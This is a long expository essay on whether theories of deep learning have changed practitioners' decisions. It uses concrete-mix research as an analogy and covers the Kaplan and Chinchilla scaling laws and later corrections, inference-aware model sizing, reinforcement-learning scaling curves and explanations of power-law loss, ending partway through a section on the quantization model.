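# When theories of deep learning changed what practitioners did

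## Measured patterns, fitted formulas and explanations

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, and it underlies today's language models and image generators. Theories of deep learning are attempts to explain why this training works, including why error falls so smoothly as networks grow and why a network large enough to memorize its training examples usually performs well on new ones too. In most of the famous cases, engineers noticed a pattern, measured it and built on it before anyone had explained why it held, and some of these patterns are still unexplained.

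Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a proper theory is on its way, but they concede that engineers find their methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They point out that physics often developed the same way. Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm measured first, and the deeper reasons came later. People disagree about whether theory has helped deep learning at all, but it is easier to check which decisions about training or safety an explanation changed.

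### How training works

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A small modern language model has a few billion of them. Simon and colleagues reduce a deep learning system to an architecture, a dataset, an objective and an update rule. Anyone running the training can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step, but the parts interact in ways too complicated to follow.

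A language model is trained on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces the loss, a measure of error, which here is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at one in ten, it is 2.3.

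The gradient gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Each update moves all the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the loss fluctuates or diverges. Calculating the gradient over the whole dataset for every update would take far too much computation, so each update uses a batch, a sample of the data. A bigger batch gives a less noisy gradient but takes more computation. Most developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update.

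*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives values from actual training runs. The model with 7 billion parameters went through 1.1 million updates with about 20 million tokens in each batch, or 22 trillion tokens in total. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stayed at 0.0003. The update rule multiplies the learning rate by the weight-decay coefficient, which was 0.06, so each update shrank the weights by about 0.002 percent. Over 1.1 million updates, this would shrink any weight to almost zero unless the gradient kept restoring it.

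A network can overfit, meaning that it memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, so developers measure its loss on held-out data as well as on the training data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the textbook picture, in which a model with too little capacity misses the pattern and a model with too much memorizes the labels. In this picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as capacity grows. Large neural networks often don't follow that curve, and theorists have worked to explain why.

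Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied body of text. This stage takes most of the computation, which developers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The K2-Horizon team then continued with the same objective on more carefully chosen data and longer documents. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model acts, for example by writing code in a sandbox or querying a search engine, something scores the outcome, and the update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When no program can check the answer, the score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers.

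Developers have to choose the learning rate, batch size and weight decay before a training run starts. Repeating a flagship run twenty times to find the best settings would be too expensive, so they experiment on small models and extrapolate. A good explanation of how the best settings change with model size could save a lot of money.

### From a pattern to a piece of advice

A pattern, a formula for it, a reason for it and the advice people draw from it are different things, though they are easy to confuse. Research on concrete illustrates the differences. In the 1910s builders measured cement carefully but guessed at the water. In *Design of Concrete Mixtures*, Abrams (1919) used about 50,000 tests to argue that the water needed more care than the cement. As long as a mix was wet enough to work with, more water relative to cement made the concrete weaker, whatever had caused the amount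 of water to change. This is a regularity, meaning a pattern that people have measured repeatedly before anyone explains why it holds. In deep learning the measurements come from many training runs.

Abrams then fitted a curve to the results:

S = A / Bˣ

In Abrams's formula for concrete, S = A/B^x, S is the compressive strength and x is the volume of water divided by the volume of cement. For one set of conditions, A was 14,000 and B was 8.2, with strength in pounds per square inch. A ratio of 0.77 gives a strength of about 2,770, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about 1,670. Adding less than two gallons of water per bag of cement therefore reduces the strength by about 40 percent. A formula like this is a fitted law, meaning that its constants come from measurements and it predicts a result without explaining the cause. The constants change with the quality of the cement and the age of the concrete,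 and Abrams left the driest mixes off the plot because they did not fit the curve.

Abrams prescribed using the least water that still leaves the concrete mix workable. He reached this prescription without any explanation of what the water was doing inside the concrete.

An explanation derives a regularity from assumptions about what lies underneath it, which for deep learning means the data, the network or the training process. *Contribution to the Concrete Strength versus Water-Cement Ratio Relationship* (2008) explains the strength of concrete from three such assumptions: it depends on the strength of the cement paste, the strength of the paste depends on how porous it is, and the water-cement ratio determines the porosity. Water that the cement does not take up leaves pores behind as the concrete dries. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that good explanations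 also support counterfactual reasoning, meaning that they let people work out what would happen if something else changed. The paper finds that deep learning has partial explanations at best by that standard.

Abrams' formula predicts the same strength for two concretes with the same water-cement ratio. The 2008 paper adds a second variable, such as the cement content, and concludes that the one with more cement is weaker, which matches experiments. The porosity account makes this result less surprising, since more paste at the same ratio probably means more pores in the same volume.

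Suppose a builder uses less cement while keeping the water-cement ratio fixed. The builder may have read about porosity, or may be following Abrams's earlier advice to save money by using as little cement as a given ratio allowed. Both reasons lead to the same mix, so nobody can tell which one the builder acted on without the builder's notes. Much of the evidence from deep learning has this problem.

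### Four questions about a decision

A theory and a practice can agree without one having caused the other. To credit an explanation with a change in practice, four questions need answers:

1. Is there a documented decision, meaning a setting, rule or policy that a particular developer adopted?
2. Did the explanation come before the decision?
3. Does the decision follow from the explanation, or would the measured pattern (or a formula fitted to it) have led to it anyway?
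4. Did the result improve when people followed the advice?

The K2-Horizon report is a good test case because it is unusually candid about the reasons for the team's choices. The team tried many learning rates on dense models of several sizes and found that the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the parameter count. The production models follow this rule. The parameter count grows 4.6 times between the 7-billion and 32-billion models, so the rate should fall from 0.0003 to about 0.00014, and the team used 0.00015. The report documents this decision and also notes that the rule agrees with a shift that Yang and colleagues had shown in 2022, in work that grew out of a theory of very wide networks. Relevant theory therefore existed beforehand, but the team took the rule from its own measurements, which would have been enough without the theory. The report doesn't compare this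 rule with others at full scale, so whether a different rate would have worked better there is unknown.

For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the team first aimed for a batch size of 67 million tokens because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a similar amount of training data, had used 63 million. To test this on small models, the team shrank the batch in proportion to the square root of the token budget, following earlier work by Bergsma and colleagues, and compared the result with a batch half as large. Halving the batch lowered the final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent at the three widths tested. On held-out data, it lowered the loss by 1.1 percent at the narrowest width and 0.4 percent at the widest, but raised it by 0.1 percent at the middle width. The scaling rule helped to design the test, but the team halved its target to 34 million tokens because of the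 direct comparison, even though the evidence was not overwhelming.

The team offered no theory or formula for some choices. It copied the depth and width of three dense models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which it treated as established baselines. Practitioners probably make many choices this way.

Asking first what decision an idea changed also helps avoid overrating famous ideas. Jeffares and van der Schaar examine three well-known phenomena, including the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network if trained alone. They consider the evidence for it strong. But the known way to find the subnetwork is to train the large network first, so the finding gives no usable way to save computation at the start. The three papers that introduced these phenomena had 7,272 citations by June 2025, yet Jeffares and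 van der Schaar see little sign of the phenomena in real applications. They still see value in using the phenomena to stress-test broad theories, but not in inventing a narrow hypothesis for each one. They argue that an explanation can be as accurate as another that helps practitioners and still be of no use to them.

### Predicting something new or deriving what was known

Most explanations of deep learning came after the patterns they explain, which raises an old question about how much credit a theory deserves for fitting results that were already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by luck. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued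 that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the evidence does not itself strengthen it, but that people who do so usually have independent grounds for the hypothesis, and those grounds deserve the credit.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why Whewell's side is appealing. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person's hundredth prediction more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. Colin Howson used an urn of black and white tickets to argue against the extreme view that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and estimates the share of black ones from the draws. The data support this estimate very well, even though it was built to fit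 them. Even defenders of prediction now mostly accept that fitting known facts gives a theory some support, according to *State of the field*, a survey of the debate.

Fitted laws in deep learning resemble Howson's urn, and they can be trusted as long as the next training run resembles the runs used to fit them. An explanation adjusted until it reproduces a known curve has weaker support, because other assumptions might have reproduced the curve just as well. Simon and colleagues list several rival explanations of why loss falls as a power law with scale, and note that none can reliably predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

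A theory can still gain support from a fact that was already known, provided the theory was not built to fit it. Philosophers call evidence that meets this condition "use-novel". Einstein did not use the known drift in Mercury's orbit to construct relativity, so the drift counted in the theory's favor. Critics reply that this makes a theory's standing depend on what its author was thinking. A more practical test for engineering is whether developers can use an explanation to make choices that the measurements did not cover, such as how to set a learning rate for a kind of network that nobody has yet tried. If the explanation only reproduces a fitted law, developers can follow the law without it.

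### What the public record can support

The most useful documents are technical reports that give both a decision and its reason. Configuration files and training logs show which setting a team used, but seldom why. Published policies are the equivalent for safety decisions. Ablations, experiments that change or remove one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, are the best evidence on whether the advice helped. All of these sources have gaps. For example, a report comes out after the work is over, and it may include a derivation added later to justify a choice that began as a hunch.

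The K2-Horizon team released its training logs and code and remarked that the decisions behind open-weight models rarely become public. Developers of closed models disclose even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford-led annual scoring of developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training computation among the most opaque areas. Some of that drop may reflect the index's stricter criteria for several indicators. But the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as scoring zero on model information, which includes size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release model weights, scored only 32 and 26 overall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta published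 no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

The public record therefore comes largely from developers who choose to publish. If OpenAI or Google has published no reason for a setting, that is very weak evidence that theory did not influence the choice.

Citations can't show whether a theory changed what practitioners did. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports a survey in which 9,380 authors across academic fields explained 17,154 of their own citations. In 54 percent of cases, the cited work had little or no influence on them. The journal version, *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), says that many citations serve a rhetorical purpose. Authors read famous papers more closely, and citations of those papers are more likely to reflect influence. Even so, a team can take a theory paper seriously, cite it, and still get its learning rates from a sweep,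 as the K2-Horizon team did.

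## Scaling laws and the choice between a larger model and more data

A developer who knows how many chips are available, and for how long, has more or less fixed the computation for a training run. That computation can go into a larger model or into more training tokens, and the developer has to pick the split in advance. Passing one token forward through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens, the total in FLOP is therefore

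C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. In 2020 and again in 2022, researchers used the results of small training runs to fit formulas for the best balance between model size and data. Developers of very large models acted on both formulas, though the two gave very different answers.

### The case for larger models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported experiments at OpenAI on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and computation, as long as the other two factors weren't limiting performance. In a power law, each doubling of one quantity changes the other by the same factor, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent whether the model was small or large.

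"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens, stopping well before the loss levels off.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems to contradict other numbers in the same work, since the loss fell slightly faster with more data (an exponent of 0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). But the 0.095 came from models that had learned all they could from a limited dataset. The budget rule came from learning curves, where the loss dropped quickly with further updates towards a limit set by model size. Once a model is near that limit, more updates barely reduce the loss, and only a larger model lowers the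 limit.

OpenAI followed this advice when it trained GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the team wrote that, based on Kaplan's analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. At its budget of about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's formula would have called for an even larger model and less data, roughly 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Something else, perhaps hardware, seems to have determined GPT-3's exact size.

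The evidence for DeepMind's Gopher is weaker. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and, like GPT-3, was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) mentions the 2020 power laws and GPT-3's success in its introduction, but gives no reason for Gopher's size there or in its methods section. A few months later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the Gopher paper, wrote in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that many recent large models had used about 300 billion tokens, following Kaplan's advice and GPT-3's setup. That probably applies to Gopher, though they wrote it while arguing that the advice was wrong.

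### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained models of various sizes, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it found the model with the lowest loss. It then fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of these models. The best model size and the best number of training tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is the amount of training compute.

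The next method fixed the amount of computation instead. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the full budget. They plotted final loss against model size for each budget, which produced U-shaped graphs called isoFLOP curves, and fitted a parabola to each one to find the size with the lowest loss. The exponents were 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for data.

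Finally, they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite time on finite data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The formula's three-term form came from statistical theory, which has a standard way of breaking down prediction error. Existing theoretical results for simpler settings suggested exponents of about one half, but the measured exponents were well below that, and the team based its advice on the measured values.

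### Working out the optimum

To find the best split, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, the two removable parts of the loss are equal once each is multiplied by its exponent. Solving for N and D gives

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

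where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both powers are about one half, and the model and the dataset should grow together.

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². With unrounded constants, G is 1.30 and the exponent for N is 0.457, so the best model has about 40 billion parameters and trains on 2.4 trillion tokens. The method based on training curves gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens for the same budget.

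Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced this disagreement to mistakes in the fit. They had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 points from the image file of a published chart, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They then refitted the formula to these points. The table compares the two sets of constants and the split each implies at Gopher's budget.

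| | E | A | α | B | β | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The main cause was that the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The team confirmed this. Early stopping also explains why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would need about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

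### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind tested the advice on a full-size model. Its methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team chose the top of that range, partly to limit the amount of data it would need. It named the model Chinchilla and trained its 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The faulty fit did little harm because of this choice, but a team that trusted only the fitted formula would have built a much smaller model.

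In the formula with the refitted constants, limited data adds more to Gopher's loss (0.13) than limited size does (about 0.05). For Chinchilla, each adds 0.08. Chinchilla's total loss is only slightly lower than Gopher's, 1.97 compared with 2.00, but most of each total is the unavoidable E, and the removable part is about 14 percent smaller.

Chinchilla scored much higher than Gopher on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on Chinchilla's better results at predicting text, because its training data was four times as large and so more likely to include the test passages.

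Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in ways unrelated to the split between model size and data. The team used an improved version of the optimizer (the update rule), stored the weights more precisely during training, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the data mixture. In a trial with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and more precise weights alone clearly outperformed the old setup. Some of Chinchilla's advantage must have come from these changes, but two large runs are too few to show how much. A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the split better. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each model, the team trained one with 2.8 billion parameters, the size given by its own rule, and one with 4.7 billion, the size given by the 2020 rule. Both had the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

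### Why the two studies disagreed

The difference between exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 matters most when developers extrapolate. With 1,000 times more computation, the 2020 rule would make the model about 155 times larger, and the 2022 rule about 32 times. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the difference. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate was still high at the point where a short run would have ended, and the loss there was higher than a shorter schedule would have given.

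Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other possible causes with more than 900 training runs. They started from a close imitation of the 2020 setup and changed one thing after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text:

| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
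| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also decay the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10 percent in the larger models and 90 percent in the smallest, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. The warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero, distorted the results in a similar way. It lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model, and at low budgets the best stopping point fell inside it. Small models needed extra tokens to get through the warmup, so the best model at those budgets looked smaller than it should have. The batch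 was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

DeepMind's paper gave better advice than the earlier work but was mostly wrong about why the earlier advice had failed. The learning-rate decay that DeepMind had blamed moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last setup in the table reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, got a similar answer mostly by calculation. The 2020 study had left the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, out of its parameter count because the trends looked cleaner without them. In a model with around 20 million parameters, that table holds about half of them. Pearce and Song restated the 2022 formula without embeddings and simulated 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. The exponent was 0.74 with the original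 constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They then trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 counting all the parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

Both studies attribute the 2020 exponent largely to how the experiments counted and trained small models, but their explanations differ in part. Pearce and Song did not examine the warmup, and they were explaining the published exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues started from the raw value of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 to allow for their large batches.

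The advice had already changed by the time both diagnoses appeared in June 2024, more than two years after Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues note that later work had already shown the 2022 rule to give better models. It is hard to find a large training run whose size changed because of either explanation. They did affect how researchers should run scaling studies, since small experiments can mislead unless someone counts all the computation and tunes each model size separately. They also gave some reassurance, because a developer with different data would have had less reason to trust the 2022 rule if the disagreement had come from the datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance held up.

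The refit mattered more to other researchers than to anyone choosing a model size. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that theorists had tried to explain the original constants, and some later cost calculations used them too. Researchers are still working out why models and data should grow equally. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are one third for general reasons. The best number of tokens per parameter would then be the same at every scale, but developers would still have to measure the constants that set it.

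Researchers are still adjusting the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines the separate exponents of the 2022 formula with the way the 2020 formula linked size and data. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting larger models was about two thirds lower than the 2022 formula's, but for the most distant predictions the improvement was only about 6 percent.

### Smaller models and longer training

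The 2022 rule gives the model that reaches a given loss with the least training compute, but users then run that model, sometimes for trillions of tokens. Each token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model saves money on every answer.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. They fixed the loss the developer wants and minimized

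6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss with more training data. It needs about 2.4 × 10²² fewer FLOP in use and about 0.7 × 10²² more in training, which reduces the total by 17 percent. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which reduces the total by 28 percent. The calculation requires a forecast of demand before training, and that forecast could easily be wrong.

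Practice changed before the theory did. Sardana and colleagues report that the LLaMA team, whose first models came out in 2023, had already given cheaper use as a reason for training small models longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same reason. Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than was compute-optimal and found that they beat compute-optimal models that cost the same to run. Since then, the ratios of training data to model size have become extreme, as in the smallest of the K2-Horizon models.

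| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 (largest) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 (smallest) | 2024 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 | 7 billion | 22 trillion | about 3,100 |

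*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) puts the compute-optimal amount of training data for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, so Meta used about 75 times as many. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have trained a model with about 77 billion parameters. The refitted formula predicts that the larger model's loss would have been about 0.05 lower, but running it would have taken nearly ten times as much computation per token.

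That 0.05 is probably too low. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at 10,000, though they had the resources to go that far only with their smallest model, which had 150 million parameters. When they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of extra data at the extremes. No version of the fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. Developers of today's small models train them well outside the range in which the original fit is reliable.

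Money is also only part of the reason. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) mentions the memory limits of chips and what customers will adopt. It adds that budgets are often flexible, since a team can keep training a small model for longer, and recommends treating scaling laws as rough guidance and settling the details by experiment.

### Fitted curves in recent reports

For its largest Llama 3 model, Meta fitted its own isoFLOP curves, using models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. It describes 405 billion parameters as approximately compute-optimal for its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepMind's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter would have given about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Meta thus used DeepMind's method but not its ratio, which is sensible if the constants depend on the data and the architecture. The team used the same approach to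 choose its data mixture, training several small models on each candidate mixture and predicting how a large model would perform. To test small specialized datasets with less compute, it took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and finished training it partly on the new data.

Simon and colleagues count this kind of guidance on computation among the practical benefits theory has already brought. It is clearly a benefit, but Meta needed only measurements and a curve, not an explanation of the curve's shape.

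Developers now spend a good deal of computation on reinforcement learning as well, and researchers have begun fitting curves to that. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how often a model solved 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, after every 100 training steps. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

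R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, tripling the computation from C_mid takes the model from half the possible gain to three quarters. The team chose this shape because it fitted more stably than a power law, and they left out the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours of each run.

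The formula separates how quickly a training method improves from the ceiling it reaches. A short comparison can confuse the two, since one method may improve quickly and then stall at a lower ceiling than a slower one. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the team used over 400,000 GPU-hours of such experiments to develop ScaleRL, a documented set of recommended training choices based on a fitted law.

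There is already a rival formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that most developers run out of computation long before the ceiling shows up, and lists work by Meta AI among several studies that use a straight line in the logarithm of computation:

R(C) = R₀ + B log(C/C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of computation. This can only be a local approximation, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Both formulas fitted the measured runs almost perfectly, explaining more than 99 percent of the variation on average, even though one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computation in the fit for mathematics, and less so for coding and planning. Meta's forecast for Llama 3, by comparison, went from models of at most 16 billion parameters to one of 405 billion.

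## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

Developers use fitted curves to predict a larger model's loss, but the curves don't explain why loss falls as a power law. Theorists have proposed several explanations, most of which predict an exponent that researchers can check. The exponent determines how much loss falls as models grow. If the removable part of the loss falls as N^(−0.34), where N is model size, a model ten times larger reduces that part by 54 percent. If it falls as N^(−0.076), the reduction is only 16 percent.

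Both exponents were measured on language models, but Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 describes the whole loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 describes the removable loss, which is what remains after subtracting a constant. The removable loss falls proportionally faster than the whole loss, so much of the gap between the exponents probably comes from the choice of formula. This complicates the tests of the theories, because some theorists derived an exponent for the removable loss and compared it with one measured on the whole loss.

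### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A photograph with a million pixels is a list of at least a million numbers, but photographs of real things vary in far fewer independent ways. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assumed that a trained network maps its data onto a smooth surface, or manifold, with d independent directions, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Extra parameters let the network divide the surface into smaller regions.

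Suppose the regions are N cubes with side s. Filling d dimensions takes N = s^(−d) cubes, so s = N^(−1/d). If the network predicts one constant value within each cube, its error is proportional to s and its squared error to s². Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and these networks fit a sloping flat piece in each region instead. A sloping piece misses a smooth curve by only about s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴ and

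L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The loss used for language models has the same exponent as it approaches its minimum. In d dimensions, halving the side of every cube takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many in four dimensions and about a trillion times in forty.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial data whose dimension they could choose. A fixed random network, the teacher, labeled inputs with 2 to 19 varying features, and student networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. They estimated the dimension d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the students' last hidden layer, and the estimate closely matched 4/α, where α is the measured exponent. Some less obvious predictions also held. When the teacher added a function of three features to a function of six others, the exponent depended on the six-feature part, not on all nine features.

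The theory did worse on language. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small GPT-2 model. Their measurement is consistent with the theory, because the argument strictly proves only that α is at least 4/d, and a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But a lower bound is not much use for forecasting. The derivation also concerns the removable loss, and an exponent of 0.34 for that loss would imply a dimension of only 12, making the mismatch larger.

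In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of data. With D training examples on a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new example to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent also depends on the dimension. They called this behavior resolution-limited and added a variance-limited case, in which the growing resource is already plentiful. If a small network has a huge dataset, more examples only reduce the random difference between the sample and the population it came from. The extra loss then falls as 1/D, because the variance of an average falls at that rate.

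| What grows | What stays fixed | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A much larger model | Depends on the data, typically 4/d |
| Model | A much larger dataset | Depends on the data, typically 4/d |
| Dataset | A much smaller model | 1 |
| Model width | A much smaller dataset | 1 |

With an exponent of 1, the loss falls quickly, but only toward a floor set by the other resource. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both kinds of scaling occur together in the linear models it studies, with a data-dependent exponent for the bottleneck resource and an exponent of 1 for the other.

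Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 where they expected them, across several architectures and datasets. However, the networks in one test had only about 1,000 parameters, and the other test used only about 100 training examples. On standard image datasets, the relation between exponent and dimension was less clear. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories did not change the exponent, but adding noise to the images changed it a lot. This suggests that the structure of the inputs affects the exponent more than the labels do.

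### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from a different picture, in which a network learns separate skills or facts that it either has or lacks. They called these quanta. Some, such as continuing a numbered list, help with many predictions, and others help only rarely. The team assumed that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th most common one is needed with probability

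p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Summing the probabilities of the unlearned quanta gives a removable loss proportional to n^(−α). If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the model-size exponent is α. If a network needs to see a quantum τ times to learn it, the last quantum learned satisfies D × p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the data exponent is α/(α+1).

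A dataset built to match these assumptions contained 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The predicted exponents were 0.4 for model size and 0.29 for data, and the measured losses roughly followed them. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, which shows how new abilities can appear suddenly while overall loss falls steadily.

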